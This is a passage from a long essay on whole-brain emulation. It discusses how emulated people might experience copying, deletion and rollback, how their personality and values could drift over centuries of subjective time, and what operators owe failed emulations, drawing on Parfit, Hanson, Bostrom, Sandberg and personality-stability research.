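| The person becomes certain of things that the facts contradict, such as that every visitor is an impostor | Psychosis | Call a psychiatrist, and check sleep and isolation |

These patterns can overlap, and no study shows how long is too long for symptoms to last after an event like this. Starting treatment would be sensible if the scores haven't begun to fall after about two weeks, because the disorder is hard to treat once established. In *Cognitive-behaviour therapy for depersonalisation disorder* (2005), 21 patients learned to interpret their symptoms as less threatening. They improved on average, and 29% no longer had the disorder at the end, but the study had no untreated group for comparison. *The Treatment of Depersonalization-Derealization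 Disorder* (2024) calls the research on treatments inadequate.

Staff should also look closely at anyone who takes the news very well. The damped state that Sierra and Berrios describe, alert but emotionally flat, could easily look like composure. The pit test can help detect it. If the original's heart raced at the edge and the emulated person's barely changes, either the virtual heart is at fault or the person is feeling very little, which could also explain the calm reaction to the news.

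## Copying, deleting and restoring a person

People who know they are emulated also know that an operator can copy them, delete them or restore them to an earlier state. The emulated workers in Hanson's forecast treat this as routine. The closest evidence on whether people could treat it that way comes from those who have lost a few hours of memory, who know they will soon die, or who have judged imaginary cases.

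### What the person goes through

Copying need not feel like anything to the person copied. Suppose an operator saves Anna's state while she sleeps on Monday night and starts two people from it on Tuesday morning. Both remember Monday and feel that they are Anna, and neither can tell by introspection which of them the operator calls the copy. The hardship comes from their circumstances, because there are two Annas but only one husband, job and home. If staff simply announce which of them goes home, the other suddenly loses her marriage. If Anna had agreed before the save to a rule such as drawing lots, one of them would still suffer that loss, but both would at least remember agreeing to the rule.

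If the operator deletes one of the Annas on Tuesday night while she is asleep or paused, she feels nothing. Any suffering comes earlier, in the hours when she knows what will happen.

Now suppose that only one Anna lives through Tuesday, and that night the operator rolls her back to Monday's saved state. The person who wakes on Wednesday remembers Monday, but nobody remembers Anna's Tuesday. The deleted Anna also left behind someone with her memories up to Monday, but nobody who remembered the day she had just lived. The main difference is that after a deletion the person who continues is already running, while after a rollback the operator still has to start her. Rollback will probably frighten people less, because no other Anna goes home to the husband, but anyone who dreads deletion has much the same reason to dread rollback.

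### What a copy should fear

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that continuity matters more than identity. Weaver and Turri retell his best-known case in *Personal Identity and Persisting as Many*. A machine scans him on Earth without destroying him and builds a replica on Mars. Parfit thought the replica was somebody else, since each could be hurt without the other feeling it. But he also thought that dying while a replica lived on was about as good as ordinary survival, because the replica would carry on his memories, plans and character. He compared the dying man to someone who takes a sleeping pill that erases his memory of the last half-hour before sleep. People take such pills without terror, even though they will wake up remembering nothing from that half-hour.

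Some supporters of emulation disagree. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) describes a view on which every copy immediately becomes a distinct person, so ending it is a death. It also describes the view that identity consists mainly of memories, in which case deletion might be permissible in some circumstances as long as the memories persist. A third possibility is that one person can live in several places at once, so both Annas are Anna.

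| View | What ends with a copy that has lived apart for eight hours | What ends after ten years apart |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity matters more than identity | Very little, since nearly all its memories and plans go on in someone else | A great deal |
| Each copy is a new person | A whole person, with the future they would have had | A whole person, with ten years of their own life behind them |
| One person can have several bodies | One day in a life that continues elsewhere | Ten years of that life |

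On the first and third views, an operator can make deletion much less bad by keeping copies' lives short, but on the second view, a short life doesn't make deletion acceptable.

None of these views settles how much the copies' suffering counts while they are running. Bostrom argues that two brains in identical states have two experiences. Otherwise, copying a mind in severe pain would add no pain, and in an infinite universe nobody could ever cause any pain, because every possible brain state probably exists somewhere already. He treats this as a separate question from how many persons there are. An operator who believes that all the copies are one Anna should therefore still count 1,000 headaches if 1,000 copies have one each.

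### A thousand lost afternoons

Hanson calls a copy made for one short task a spur. In the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, he says he expects most emulated people to be spurs, which last a few hours before they end or retire. According to the website for his book, firms would usually copy whole teams together, so a spur might at least spend its time with colleagues in the same position. He thinks spurs would see their end as something like a lost afternoon rather than a death.

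Suppose an engineer agrees to let an operator make 1,000 copies of her, each of whom spends eight subjective hours on a different design. The operator keeps the best design and deletes all the copies. The copies lived a total of 8,000 subjective hours, or 500 waking days of 16 hours, that nobody remembers.

"Lost afternoon" is a poor description of the engineer's situation, because she never had those hours to lose. It is also doubtful for a copy, who lived through the afternoon but didn't get the evening. How the copy should regard that depends on which view in the table one accepts.

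If the engineer makes 1,000 short-lived copies of herself every working day, 250,000 copies will have lived and ended after a year of 250 working days. She will remember being the one who continued all 250 times. Anyone who wakes with her memories on the next working morning should put the odds that they are a copy at 1,000 to 1, even though they remember always being the one who went home. Her relaxed attitude to the arrangement is weak evidence of how the copies felt, because no copy ever came back to tell her.

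The economist Bryan Caplan argues on Econlib (2016) that Hanson's whole forecast depends on which people get emulated. He expects owners to copy the most "robot-like" people and treat them as slaves. If he is right, a workforce of calm spurs wouldn't show that an ordinary person could live this way. In another Econlib (2016) post, he says that Hanson greatly overstates the quality of emulated life, and quotes Hanson's assurance that emulated workers need not suffer "sudden unexpected death". A spur's death is expected, but a person can dread a scheduled death as much as an accidental one.

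### Lost time in living people

During an attack of transient global amnesia, people suddenly stop forming new memories, usually for several hours. They know who they are and can hold a conversation, but often keep asking the same anxious questions. Afterwards, their memory works normally except for a permanent gap for those hours. Their families don't mourn the person who lived through the gap, which supports Hanson's view. But patients don't know during the attack that they will forget it, so the condition can't show how that knowledge feels.

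Sedated patients are a closer comparison to a spur. Doctors often give midazolam before an unpleasant procedure, and many patients can follow instructions throughout but later remember little or nothing. They agree to this in advance, so people can evidently accept a short stretch of experience that they will forget. However, they agree to it expecting to wake up afterwards. A spur is like the patient during the procedure, but without the drug's calming effect. Some patients also wince during the procedure, which shows that forgetting pain later doesn't prevent it at the time.

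The longer the rollback, the greater the loss. Few people would mind losing the memory of an afternoon at their desk, but someone who lost five years might not recognise their own child. A five-year rollback would do the same to an emulated person. At 1,000 times normal speed, with one save per calendar day, a crash would erase about 1.4 subjective years on average, so the operator should save at least once every subjective day.

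### How people judge copying and uploading

Most people seem less troubled by duplication than philosophers are. Weaver and Turri ran six online experiments, each with 100 to 154 new participants in the United States. In the first, a man called Derek enters a teletransporter on Earth, and one figure steps out on Venus and hugs his wife while another steps out on Mars and hugs his mother. Seventy percent said that Derek hugged both women. In another story, surgeons put half of Derek's brain into each of two new bodies. There, 73% gave the same answer, but only 51% placed him in both recovery rooms when asked where he was.

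It made no difference whether the two figures were apart for a second, an hour or a week, or whether one gained weight while the other lost it. So the public may lean towards thinking that one person can have several bodies. *One but not the same* argues that some experiments on identity fail to measure whether people think there is one person or two, and recommends looking at how people use names and pronouns. That criticism probably matters less here, since most of the evidence comes from participants choosing sentences about what "Derek" did.

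A more serious limitation is that the participants judged Derek's case as observers, and neither version of Derek faced deletion in the stories. Someone might say that both are Derek and still panic on learning that they are the Derek on Mars and will be deleted in an hour.

Studies of attitudes to uploading have the same weakness. In *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology*, Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues (2018) asked 952 people in four studies about a scientist who moves his mind into a computer. Familiarity with science fiction predicted approval throughout, and concern with moral purity predicted condemnation. In one study of 221 people, each extra point on a seven-point scale of death anxiety went with about 0.15 points more approval. The link weakened to 0.11, and was no longer statistically reliable, after the researchers allowed for disgust and moral views.

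Laakasuo and colleagues conclude that people see uploading as extending life rather than ending it. They base this partly on a finding that people who condemn suicide approve of uploading more. But by their own description, high scores on the suicide scale meant accepting suicide, so the result seems to show the opposite.

*Would you exchange your soul for immortality* (2023) found that, among 1,007 people, those who believed in an afterlife approved of uploading less than those who didn't (3.9 against 4.6 out of 7). The study deliberately used a story in which the uploaded scientist's body died, so that nobody would imagine two copies of him. The results therefore don't show what people think of duplication.

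Specialists disagree about whether emulation could revive a person. From April to June 2025, McKenzie and colleagues surveyed 22 people who work on biostasis, the preservation of people after death in the hope of reviving them. Sixteen (73%) at least leaned towards thinking that emulation could be genuine revival with continuity of experience, and five (23%) leaned against. More than half of the 46 people invited didn't reply, and several of the authors work for organisations that preserve brains. McKenzie and colleagues also cite a survey in which 40% of philosophers considered teletransportation death and 35% considered it survival.

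One respondent said that a faithful emulation of someone who looked forward to emulation would remain enthusiastic, while an emulation of someone with philosophical doubts would be uncomfortable unless that person had made peace with the idea beforehand. For an operator, this means the original's views about copying and deletion belong in the baseline.

### Facing the end

Some dying people are calmer than outsiders expect. In 2017 the psychologist Amelia Goranson and colleagues found that blog posts by terminally ill people and the last words of condemned prisoners were more positive than what healthy people imagined they would write in the same position. But people who blog about dying may be unusually composed, and prisoners who speak before an execution have an audience. Most of them also had months or years to prepare, while a spur has a few hours.

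A spur also leaves no widow or orphans, because someone with its memories goes home to the family. That removes one of the main sorrows of dying, though a spur that sees itself as a separate person may resent the one who goes home. No friends outside will remember the spur's own few hours.

Linssen and Lemmens (2016), in *Embodiment in Whole-Brain Emulation and its Implications for Death Anxiety*, argue that uploading wouldn't end the fear of death. Good engineering can make permanent loss very unlikely but never impossible, and a person who might otherwise live for 900 years has more to lose in an accident than one who might live for 90. Emulated people would also depend on whoever controls the hardware, and news of war, a computer virus or an economic crisis would remind them of this dependence. Backups would make death a matter of degree, since the older the saved state, the more of the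 person's life is lost.

Linssen and Lemmens also describe a virtual reality study in which researchers told participants that a university would store avatars made in their likeness for generations. When the participants learned that this wasn't true, they became so angry that the researchers stopped the study. Linssen and Lemmens take this as evidence of how people feel about a lasting likeness of themselves, but some of the anger was surely about being lied to.

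Part of the psychology behind their argument has since lost support. Terror management theory holds that reminders of death make people cling to their culture's beliefs. Inzlicht (2025) reports in *Psychologists Have Been Wrong About Death For 40 Years* that Many Labs 4, a replication project with over 2,000 participants in 21 laboratories, didn't find the effect. Tom Pyszczynski, one of the theory's founders, guided half of the laboratories, and they didn't find it either. He later co-wrote a commentary claiming that the effect appeared when researchers followed the original plan more closely. Inzlicht replies that the plan allowed several analyses and only one gave a hint of an effect.

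People fear death whether or not the theory is correct. The failed replication removes a basis for predicting how a person would change after thousands of reminders of death, but the argument that emulated people would be vulnerable doesn't depend on the theory.

### Could people train themselves to accept deletion?

Training before the scan might make copying and forgetting easier to accept. The sedated patients show that the prospect of forgetting need not be terrible, and Weaver and Turri's results suggest that many people already find it natural to think of one person in two places. Someone who sincerely held that view before the scan, and practised thinking through the details, would wake as a copy with the same conviction. Familiarity might also help, since most people fear a routine procedure less than a new one.

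But people usually overcome a fear by facing it and finding that nothing terrible happens, and a deleted copy cannot learn that. The engineer has practised ordering deletions 250 times but has never practised facing one. An operator could spare some copies at random after they have prepared for deletion. If one copy in 100 were spared, the others would have hope as well as dread, and the survivors could tell staff what it was like to expect deletion. Each survivor would also be an additional person with a claim to a full life.

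Accepting an argument may also not remove a person's fear. Parfit accepted his own argument but doubted that he could ever fully believe it, and expected to be nervous before stepping into a teletransporter. An emulated person could likewise accept his view and still beg for more time before being deleted.

If training works, it may change the person's values. Someone who stops minding their own deletion may begin to mind other people's deletion less, and someone who thinks of each day as disposable may become careless with promises. Testers should compare what the person now says about a stranger's death, or about deleting somebody else's copy, with the original's answers. They also need to tell acceptance from depression, since a person who has accepted deletion should still enjoy dinner and make plans for the version that goes on.

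Operators could avoid training by selecting people who already feel at ease with deletion, but this would introduce its own bias. PsyPost's *The dark personality trait known as Machiavellianism predicts support for mind upload* reports that people with manipulative traits approved of uploading more, as did those willing to sacrifice one person for the good of many. Approving of a fictional scientist's upload isn't the same as volunteering for one. Still, an operator choosing people for safety-critical work should check that those at ease with deletion aren't also indifferent to others.

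### Comparing policies

**Archiving or deleting.** Archiving a copy stores its final state instead of erasing it. Copies that lived only eight hours from the same starting state would probably differ little, so storing them together should be cheap. Letting them retire is far more expensive. If cost is proportional to speed, as Hanson expects, 40 years of retirement costs more than 40,000 times as much as eight hours of work. Archiving leaves open the chance of a longer life, but some people may fear that a later owner will restart them for a worse purpose. The operator should ask each person which they prefer, and shouldn't describe archiving as a rest if nobody intends to wake them.

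**Prior consent.** Before being copied, the person should agree to the task, its length, the number of copies and what will happen to the copies at the end, knowing that they will probably wake as one of them. Each copy also needs the right to change its mind, because the person who agreed had never faced the end. If 1% of 1,000 copies refuse the agreed ending, the operator has ten more people to house. An operator who can't house them shouldn't start 1,000.

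Rollback can also make consent worthless. Suppose a person would refuse a request nine times out of ten, depending on mood and wording. An operator who restarts them from the same saved state after every refusal has a 99% chance of getting a yes within 44 attempts. The person remembers only the conversation in which they agreed. Staff should therefore count every attempt and treat the first answer as the real one.

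**Notes instead of memories.** Parfit imagined a man who splits his mind in an exam, works on two solutions at once and then reunites the halves. He thought it natural to say that both streams of thought were the man's, partly because the mind soon came back together. Nobody knows how to reunite two emulated brains. Each copy's day will have altered many of the same synapses in different ways, so averaging them might damage memories the copies share. Copies can instead leave notes with their results and a personal message. If each of 1,000 copies leaves a note that takes five minutes to read, the engineer would need about 83 hours to read them all, so in practice most would go unread. Notes from ten copies would take 50 minutes.

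**Telling people about a rollback.** A restored person wakes believing it is still the day of the save, while everyone else remembers a quarrel, a promise or a new friendship. Staff should tell them at once that a rollback happened, when, why and how much time has passed. They can offer the details gradually, starting with anything other people will mention. If there is time before the rollback, the person could write a letter to their restored self. Someone who chose a rollback to escape a horrifying memory may not want the details, but should know there is a gap. Friends who made up with them during the lost period will also need to be told that the person won't remember it.

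### Signs of trouble

Refusing to stop is the clearest sign that a copy hasn't accepted its end, though the refusal may be sensible rather than a symptom of illness. Staff should honour it and then find out what the copy understood when it agreed. Less obvious signs include slowing down as the deadline approaches, inventing reasons for an extension, hiding work so that nobody else can finish it, and trying to contact the family. If copies work carefully all morning and carelessly in the last hour, the approaching end is affecting them, even if they deny it.

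Copies may also fall out with one another. They have equal claims to the same home, and each knows which remarks will hurt the other. Staff should look for copies who stop sharing results, argue over who is the "real" one, or agree to resist being deleted. Giving copies different names and work may help those who will live for months, but it could make a short-lived copy feel more like a separate person who is about to die.

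The person who continues also needs watching. They may refuse to read the notes, lie awake wondering what the others felt, or start talking about copies as if they were tools. People who have been rolled back may check the date repeatedly or keep asking friends what they said last week. Some checking is reasonable in someone who has lost a month, but it should lessen as they find that the log and their friends agree.

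## Keeping character and values stable over very long lives

An emulated person whom nobody deletes or rolls back could live far longer than any biological human has. At 1,000 times normal speed, they would experience a century in 36.5 days of outside time. Even if the brain model never ages, the person could come to care about different things or tire of living.

### Whether a very long life stays bearable

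In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams argued that an endless life would eventually be unbearable for any human. His example was Elina Makropulos, the heroine of a play by Karel Čapek. An elixir has kept her at 42 for three hundred years, and everything that could interest a woman of her character has already happened to her. Bored and cold, she refuses another dose and dies.

Williams thought that people's reason to go on living comes from desires that aren't conditional on being alive, such as the wish to finish a book or raise a child. If Makropulos's character stays the same, she eventually uses these desires up. If it changes enough to give her new ones, her later self won't be pursuing anything she cares about now, so she has no reason to look forward to becoming that person.

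John Martin Fischer replied in 1994 that some pleasures run out and others don't. A person who climbs a mountain to prove that they can has no reason to climb it again, but they can enjoy good food, music, sex or prayer indefinitely if enough time passes between occasions. Someone who wants three such pleasures a day, each of which takes a year to become fresh again, needs about 1,100 of them in rotation, however long they live.

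Fischer's reply depends on our appetite for a pleasure returning, which probably requires some forgetting. If builders gave an emulated person perfect recall as an improvement, that person might no longer enjoy hearing a symphony again.

The evidence on boredom comes from lives of ordinary length, so it may not apply to lives of several centuries. In a 2017 study by Alycia Chin and colleagues, 3,867 American adults reported their feelings through the day for up to ten days. Sixty-three percent were bored at least once, and young people were bored more often than older ones. This suggests that boredom doesn't simply build up with experience, but older people also have more say over how they spend their time, which could explain the difference.

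People also get used to good and bad events, though not to all of them. In 1978 Philip Brickman and two colleagues found that 22 lottery winners were hardly happier than 22 similar people who had not won, and took less pleasure in ordinary things such as breakfast. The sample was small, and nobody had measured the winners' happiness before they won. If the result is right, a virtual world full of spectacular pleasures might spoil the modest ones that Fischer relies on.

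In a long-running German survey that questioned the same people every year, Richard Lucas and colleagues found that the extra satisfaction that came with marriage faded within a few years. Widowed people took about eight years to return to near their earlier level of satisfaction, and most people who became severely disabled did not return to theirs. An emulated person who lost someone as close as a spouse every 20 years, and took eight years to recover each time, would spend 40% of their life recovering. For someone with a varied world, repeated loss or a hardship they never adapt to may therefore be a greater threat than boredom.

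Williams's other worry, that the survivor would be somebody else, partly depends on how fast people change.

### How far people change in an ordinary life

Psychologists usually measure lifelong stability by correlating people's scores on tests taken years apart. Roberts and DelVecchio (2000), in *The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age*, combined 3,217 such correlations from 152 longitudinal studies and adjusted them all to an interval of 6.7 years. The average correlation was .31 in childhood, .54 in the college years, .64 at age 30 and about .74 between 50 and 70.

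Earlier research seemed to show that personality keeps becoming more stable until middle age. *Personality Stability and Change* (2022), a larger meta-analysis led by Wiebke Bleidorn, covered 178,503 people in newer studies and found little increase in stability after age 25. An operator therefore shouldn't expect the personality of someone scanned at 40 to become more stable with each subjective century. The meta-analysis also found that narrow traits were less stable than broad ones.

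Correlations miss any change that everyone shares, because people keep the same ranking if they all become kinder by the same amount. *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026) estimated average changes between the ages of 15 and 90 from eight surveys covering 166,971 people in four countries. Extraversion fell by 0.78 standard deviations, openness by 0.54 and neuroticism by 0.40, while conscientiousness rose by 0.48. Life satisfaction changed by about as much. Some of these shifts probably come from jobs, children and failing health, so an emulated person who has none of these might not mature in the usual way.

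People don't expect to change this much. Wright and colleagues asked 887 Americans how much 25 characteristics change over a lifetime, and the respondents put the Big Five traits among the most stable. In 2013 Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson reported a related illusion among more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. At every age, people said their personality, values and tastes had changed a good deal in the past ten years but would change little in the next ten. The person being emulated will probably also underestimate future change when agreeing to a run of several centuries.

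The longitudinal record on values is short. Taciano Milfont and colleagues followed New Zealand adults for three years with a questionnaire based on Schwartz's values, and Michele Vecchione and colleagues followed young Italians for eight years. Both groups found that people's values stayed mostly stable relative to other people's, though the averages shifted somewhat. Eight years is too short to support a forecast for a century, and value surveys are only modestly reliable, so slow change is hard to separate from measurement error.

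Only a few studies of personality span most of a life. *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years* (Harris, Brett and colleagues, 2016) reports the longest and summarises several earlier ones.

| Ages compared | Years between | Correlations |
|---|---|---|
| About 47 and 77, American men | 30 | .28 to .74 |
| 6–12 and middle age, Hawaii | About 40 | .00 to .29 |
| About 22 and 67, Harvard alumni | 45 | .19 to .38 |
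| 5–7 and 55–62 | About 50 | .16 to .38 |
| 14 and 77, Scotland | 63 | None reliably above zero |

In the Scottish study, teachers had rated 1,208 pupils on six qualities, such as perseverance and stability of moods. Harris and colleagues recruited 174 of them at age 77 to rate themselves on the same qualities and to ask a friend or relative to rate them too. The ratings made 63 years apart showed no reliable positive correlation for any quality. A more elaborate model that allowed for differences between kinds of rater gave correlations of .26 for stability of moods and .22 for conscientiousness, but only the first was statistically significant.

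These results probably exaggerate how much the pupils changed. At 77, people's ratings of themselves correlated only .26 to .48 with ratings by someone who knew them well, so a teacher's rating on a five-point scale 63 years earlier could hardly have matched either closely. The people who replied had also been cleverer and more dependable than average as children, and correlations are lower when people in a sample differ less. *Sixteen going on sixty-six* (2019) is more encouraging. Rodica Damian and colleagues followed a large American sample for 50 years and concluded that personality has a lasting component, although people also tend to mature.

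A 16-year-old can reasonably look forward to being 66, even though they may resemble their older self only modestly. This weakens Williams's second objection, at least for a life of a century or two. It is less reassuring to an operator who gave the person a job because of the values they started with.

### Two forecasts for a century

If personality has a correlation of 0.9 from one decade to the next, and changes in different decades are independent, then its correlation with the starting personality after t years is 0.9^(t/10). If people also have a stable core, perhaps because their genes don't change, the correlation levels off above zero.

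In *Patterns of Continuity*, Fraley and Roberts (2005) drew two curves through the same adult data, one falling to zero and the other levelling off at about .55. The table uses .55 as the floor and sets both forecasts to .90 after ten years, so the forecast that levels off is 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.778^(t/10) after t years.

| Subjective years | Outside time at 1,000× | Steady decay | Levelling off |
|---|---|---|---|
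| 10 | 3.7 days | .90 | .90 |
| 30 | 11 days | .73 | .76 |
| 60 | 22 days | .53 | .65 |
| 100 | 36.5 days | .35 | .59 |
| 200 | 73 days | .12 | .55 |

A correlation between someone's first and last scores can be converted into a typical change in that person. If the spread of scores in the population stays the same, the typical difference between the two scores is SD × √(2(1 − ρ)), where ρ is the correlation. Two strangers typically differ by 1.41 SDs. After a century of steady decay, the person differs from their starting self by 1.14 SDs, about four-fifths of the difference between strangers on that trait. If the correlation levels off, the difference is 0.91 SDs. Most of the resemblance survives in that case, and the true floor is probably higher than .55 because that figure comes from questionnaires with measurement error. Even so, the change would be large enough for friends to notice.

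Small changes in the assumed yearly stability of personality make a big difference over a long life. Replication Index's *The Hierarchy of Consistency Revisited* (2019) cites an estimate by the psychologist James Conley that personality keeps a correlation of .98 from one year to the next, but calculates more than .99 from a set of 20-year data. Compounded over a century, a yearly correlation of .98 falls to .13, and one of .99 falls to .37.

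The evidence doesn't settle which forecast is right. Fraley and Roberts reanalysed the studies Roberts and DelVecchio had collected and found that the correlation between neuroticism at age 1 and later scores stayed at about .20 to .30 instead of falling to zero. That favours levelling off, but the correlations they tabulated stopped at age 30. Replication Index also describes a meta-analysis by Anusic and Schimmack which suggests that about 80% of the differences between older people are permanent, and that correlations fall to this level quickly. If so, 20-year correlations should be as high as 10-year ones, but they are lower.

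Sixty years of data can't show which forecast is right because the forecasts still differ too little by then. With questionnaires whose retest reliability is .73, true correlations of .53 and .65 would appear as about .39 and .47. In a sample the size of the Scottish one, chance alone can shift a correlation of that size by up to .12 in either direction. Studies that long also have to start with children or teenagers, whose personalities are still forming, and end when those people are old and their bodies are failing. Even a perfect 60-year study couldn't detect influences that take 150 years to have a noticeable effect.

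Emulation offers a better test. If two copies start from one saved state and live apart for 50 years, there is a century of separate change between them. If their changes are independent, the steady-decay model predicts a correlation of .35 across such pairs, and the stable-core model predicts .59. At 1,000× speed, the 50 years would take 18 days. But the test would require many people to live for 50 years partly as experimental subjects, so it makes more sense to measure copies who are living apart for other reasons.

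### Whether a mind wears out

On Overcoming Bias, Hanson repeats his guess from *The Age of Em* that emulated people would become fragile with time, and that firms would replace them with fresh scans of young humans after a few subjective centuries.

Hanson argues this by analogy with software. Programmers who keep adapting a large program to new uses find each change harder than the last, until starting again is easier. He sees the same pattern in firms, in empires, and in people, who become worse at solving unfamiliar problems as they accumulate knowledge. He concludes that complex systems that adapt tend to lose their ability to adapt further. He finds one clear exception in generalist species, which have kept adapting for eons, though the individual animals still age.

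The computer scientist Daniel Lemire objects that some old programs, such as the Linux operating system and the Apache web server, have become more flexible over decades of patching. Hanson replies in *Why Does Software Rot?*, on Overcoming Bias, that these programs lasted because they never had to change their core design, or architecture. Programmers can keep adding content, the parts that are easy to change separately, until a new environment requires a different architecture. On this view, an emulated accountant might do well for centuries in a world that still needed accounts, but fail when her work and surroundings changed completely.

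A stronger objection, from a commenter on Overcoming Bias, is that human minds decline because human cells age. Neurons die, plaques build up, and muscle and liver cells deteriorate too, even though they don't have to learn new tasks. Human brains improve for decades while taking on one task after another, which is the opposite of what Hanson's account predicts. The commenter adds that neural networks can improve through small changes that keep the system working, whereas most small changes to hand-written code break it. Hanson answers that networks still have some architecture, and that nobody has shown that all mental decline comes from ageing cells.

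Experiments on artificial networks offer some support to both sides. In 2024 Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues trained networks on long sequences of tasks and found that they gradually lost the ability to learn new ones, though no part of them had aged. The researchers largely prevented the loss by continually resetting a small fraction of the least-used units. Brains learn by different rules, so it is unclear whether either finding applies to an emulation. Resetting a person's neurons might also erase part of the person.

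Leaving cell ageing out of the model will keep an emulated person's mind flexible if the commenter is right, but not if Hanson is. Testers could check by teaching an unfamiliar subject, such as a new notation for music, to the long-lived person and to a copy started from their first saved state. If the older one learns more slowly every time, despite being rested and interested, their mind is probably losing flexibility. Hanson's figure of a few centuries is only a guess, so these tests should start in the first subjective decades.

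### Growth or corruption

Becoming more patient over a century is as much a change in character as becoming cruel. A person's later approval is weak evidence that a change was for the better, because they judge it by the values they hold after it.

In 2012, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed defining a person's values as the conclusions a simulation of them would reach after thinking for an enormous time with as much computing power as it wanted. This assumes that the thinking goes well. In a later scheme of his, a person answers questions with the help of many copies, who can consult copies of their own. If each of them thinks only briefly, they have too little time to drift far, but also too little to mature.

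Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI safety, has argued that human values may fail in unfamiliar conditions, much as machine-learning systems fail on inputs unlike their training data. People's moral feelings developed in a narrow range of circumstances, and sudden power, irresistible entertainment or clever but bad arguments might lead them to values they would once have found horrifying. An emulated person could meet all of these in their first week, as well as copies of themselves and the prospect of centuries of free time.

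Christiano's reflection and Dai's corruption could look identical from outside, since both end with a person who sincerely holds new views. How the views changed is more informative. Suppose a woman who once refused to tell any lie decides, after 80 years, that some lies are acceptable. If she changed her mind after hearing good objections and still tells the truth when it puts her at a disadvantage, that looks like growth. If the new view excuses what she was already doing, or appeared during a lonely or sleepless year, it looks more like corruption.

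An operator can also consult the earlier woman by starting a copy from the old saved state. It is better to show her several anonymous positions, including the new one, with the best case against each, and give her a few weeks to think. In a debate, her older self would have the advantage of 80 years' practice with the arguments. If she rejects the new position, that doesn't prove the change was bad, since people often can't see the point of a commitment until they have lived with it. But if she is appalled by the new view after a fair hearing, the older woman shouldn't hold a post she got because of her earlier values.

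Copies who have lived apart provide another clue to why a person's views have changed. If ten copies in different surroundings independently reach the same new view, it is more likely to be something that a person like this learns with time, whereas ten different views probably reflect their circumstances. Agreement could also come from a fault in the brain model they share, so it is stronger evidence when people running on other software agree too.

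### Ways to limit the change

An operator could cap time in a safety-critical job at the point where the typical change in a broad trait reaches half an SD. Under both forecasts that happens after about 13 subjective years, so the cap doesn't depend on which is right. At 1,000×, 13 years pass in under five outside days. The cap can apply only to the job, so that the person goes on living with whatever values they come to hold. But someone with 13 years in the post will have less experience than someone with 50, and for some work that may be a greater danger than the change in traits.

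**Fresh starts.** Starting a new person from the original saved state restores the original values exactly but loses everything learned since. This suits fast emulations, because a state saved 13 subjective years ago is less than a week behind the outside world. It also restores every flaw in the original's character. New scans of other people, as Hanson suggests, would add variety, but each new person needs their own baseline. Predecessors should hand over their work without choosing or coaching their successors, who may otherwise pick up their changed values.

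Pausing an emulated person gives staff time to examine a change before it goes further, though it doesn't reverse drift or relieve boredom. Running the person more slowly also gives staff time and is less abrupt. At 7× normal speed, a subjective century takes more than 14 years outside.

**Outside contact.** During an emulated century at 1,000×, an emulated person's biological sister ages five weeks, so her values barely change and can serve as a comparison. Contact with her might also slow changes in the emulated person's character and values. Fraley and Roberts list exchanges between people and their surroundings among the processes that shape stability, and a familiar relationship is part of a person's surroundings. Nobody has measured how much one relationship would help, and an emulated person who speaks to her sister once every few subjective years may come to find the sister's views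 quaint. Contact is likely to help more at lower speeds, which also give staff more time to notice unexpected changes.

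## Monitoring, stopping rules and legal protection

Noticing a change in an emulated person helps only if somebody has to act on it, and the operator may have reasons not to. In *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 Oxford report, judges the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with live ones. His rule for cases of doubt, quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*, is to assume that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original "and treat it correspondingly".

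Bostrom (2018), in *The Interests of Digital Minds*, defends this kind of caution with a story about two pest exterminators who have sealed a building and are about to release the gas when one hears what might be knocking inside. Being unsure whether anyone is there does not justify releasing the gas.

### Animals first

According to Inverse's *Brain emulations pose three massive moral questions and a scarily practical one*, Sandberg expects researchers to begin with pond snails and fruit flies and move on to animals such as mice. Under his rule, pinching an emulated mouse's tail is as cruel as pinching a live mouse's tail. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he suggests using virtual painkillers or leaving the pain system out of the model.

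Those two suggestions conflict with the reason for starting with animals. Tests on a mouse model without a pain system can't show whether the software makes pain too strong, so the problem would first appear in an emulated person. Builders could instead check the pain circuits while the emulated mouse is under simulated anaesthesia. Animal runs could also test sleep and long-term stability quickly, since a two-year mouse life takes 7.3 days of outside time at 100 times normal speed. However, a mouse can't report that the world feels unreal, so animal runs may miss that problem.

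Treating an emulated mouse like a live one would also give it only modest protection. Bostrom describes the British system, which requires a licence for every project, researcher and laboratory, and suggests that something similar might guide work on digital minds. That system permits painful experiments if the benefits justify them, and it covers living vertebrates, so an emulated mouse would probably fall outside it. Chomanski points out that the main American animal welfare law excludes rats and mice.

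### What operators owe a version that fails

The first human must be a volunteer who understands that the scan is fatal and may not produce a person. In the Live Science interview, Sandberg compares volunteering to assisted suicide with an unknown chance of success. He also expects some early scans to be flawed, and thinks builders would have a duty to care for the brain-damaged people those scans produce.

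This duty could become very expensive. Under his rule, if doctors may not switch off a biological patient in a certain condition, staff may not switch off an emulated person in the same condition. He worries that builders could accumulate many emulated "patients" who use a lot of computing, teach them nothing more and have no realistic hope of a cure. If one attempt in five succeeded and each failed version needed 40 subjective years of care, there would be an average of 160 subjective years of care to pay for per success.

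Sandberg is unsure whether builders may store these people while they try to make a better version. Pausing someone in misery is better than running them, because it stops the suffering and keeps repair possible. But someone has to come back to them eventually, so operators should set a review date for each case, and they shouldn't wake the first person until they have put aside enough money to care for four failures.

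Some failed emulations will be able to say whether they want to continue. A woman who has lost the original's childhood memories has failed as a copy, but she may like her life and want to keep living it. If she does, staff should let her, and stop testing her against the original. According to Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, others might have what Sandberg called "existences not worth experiencing" and be unable to say so. Doctors sometimes withdraw life support from patients who asked for that in advance, and the original could leave similar instructions before the scan.

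### Emma

In a story set in 2080, Bradley and Saad imagine that a company that worries about safety builds an emulation, Emma, from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. At first many of her settings are averages, and she has little coherent thought. After the equivalent of several million years of brain activity, she reaches a state like dreaming or psychosis. She needs the equivalent of about another million years to think clearly.

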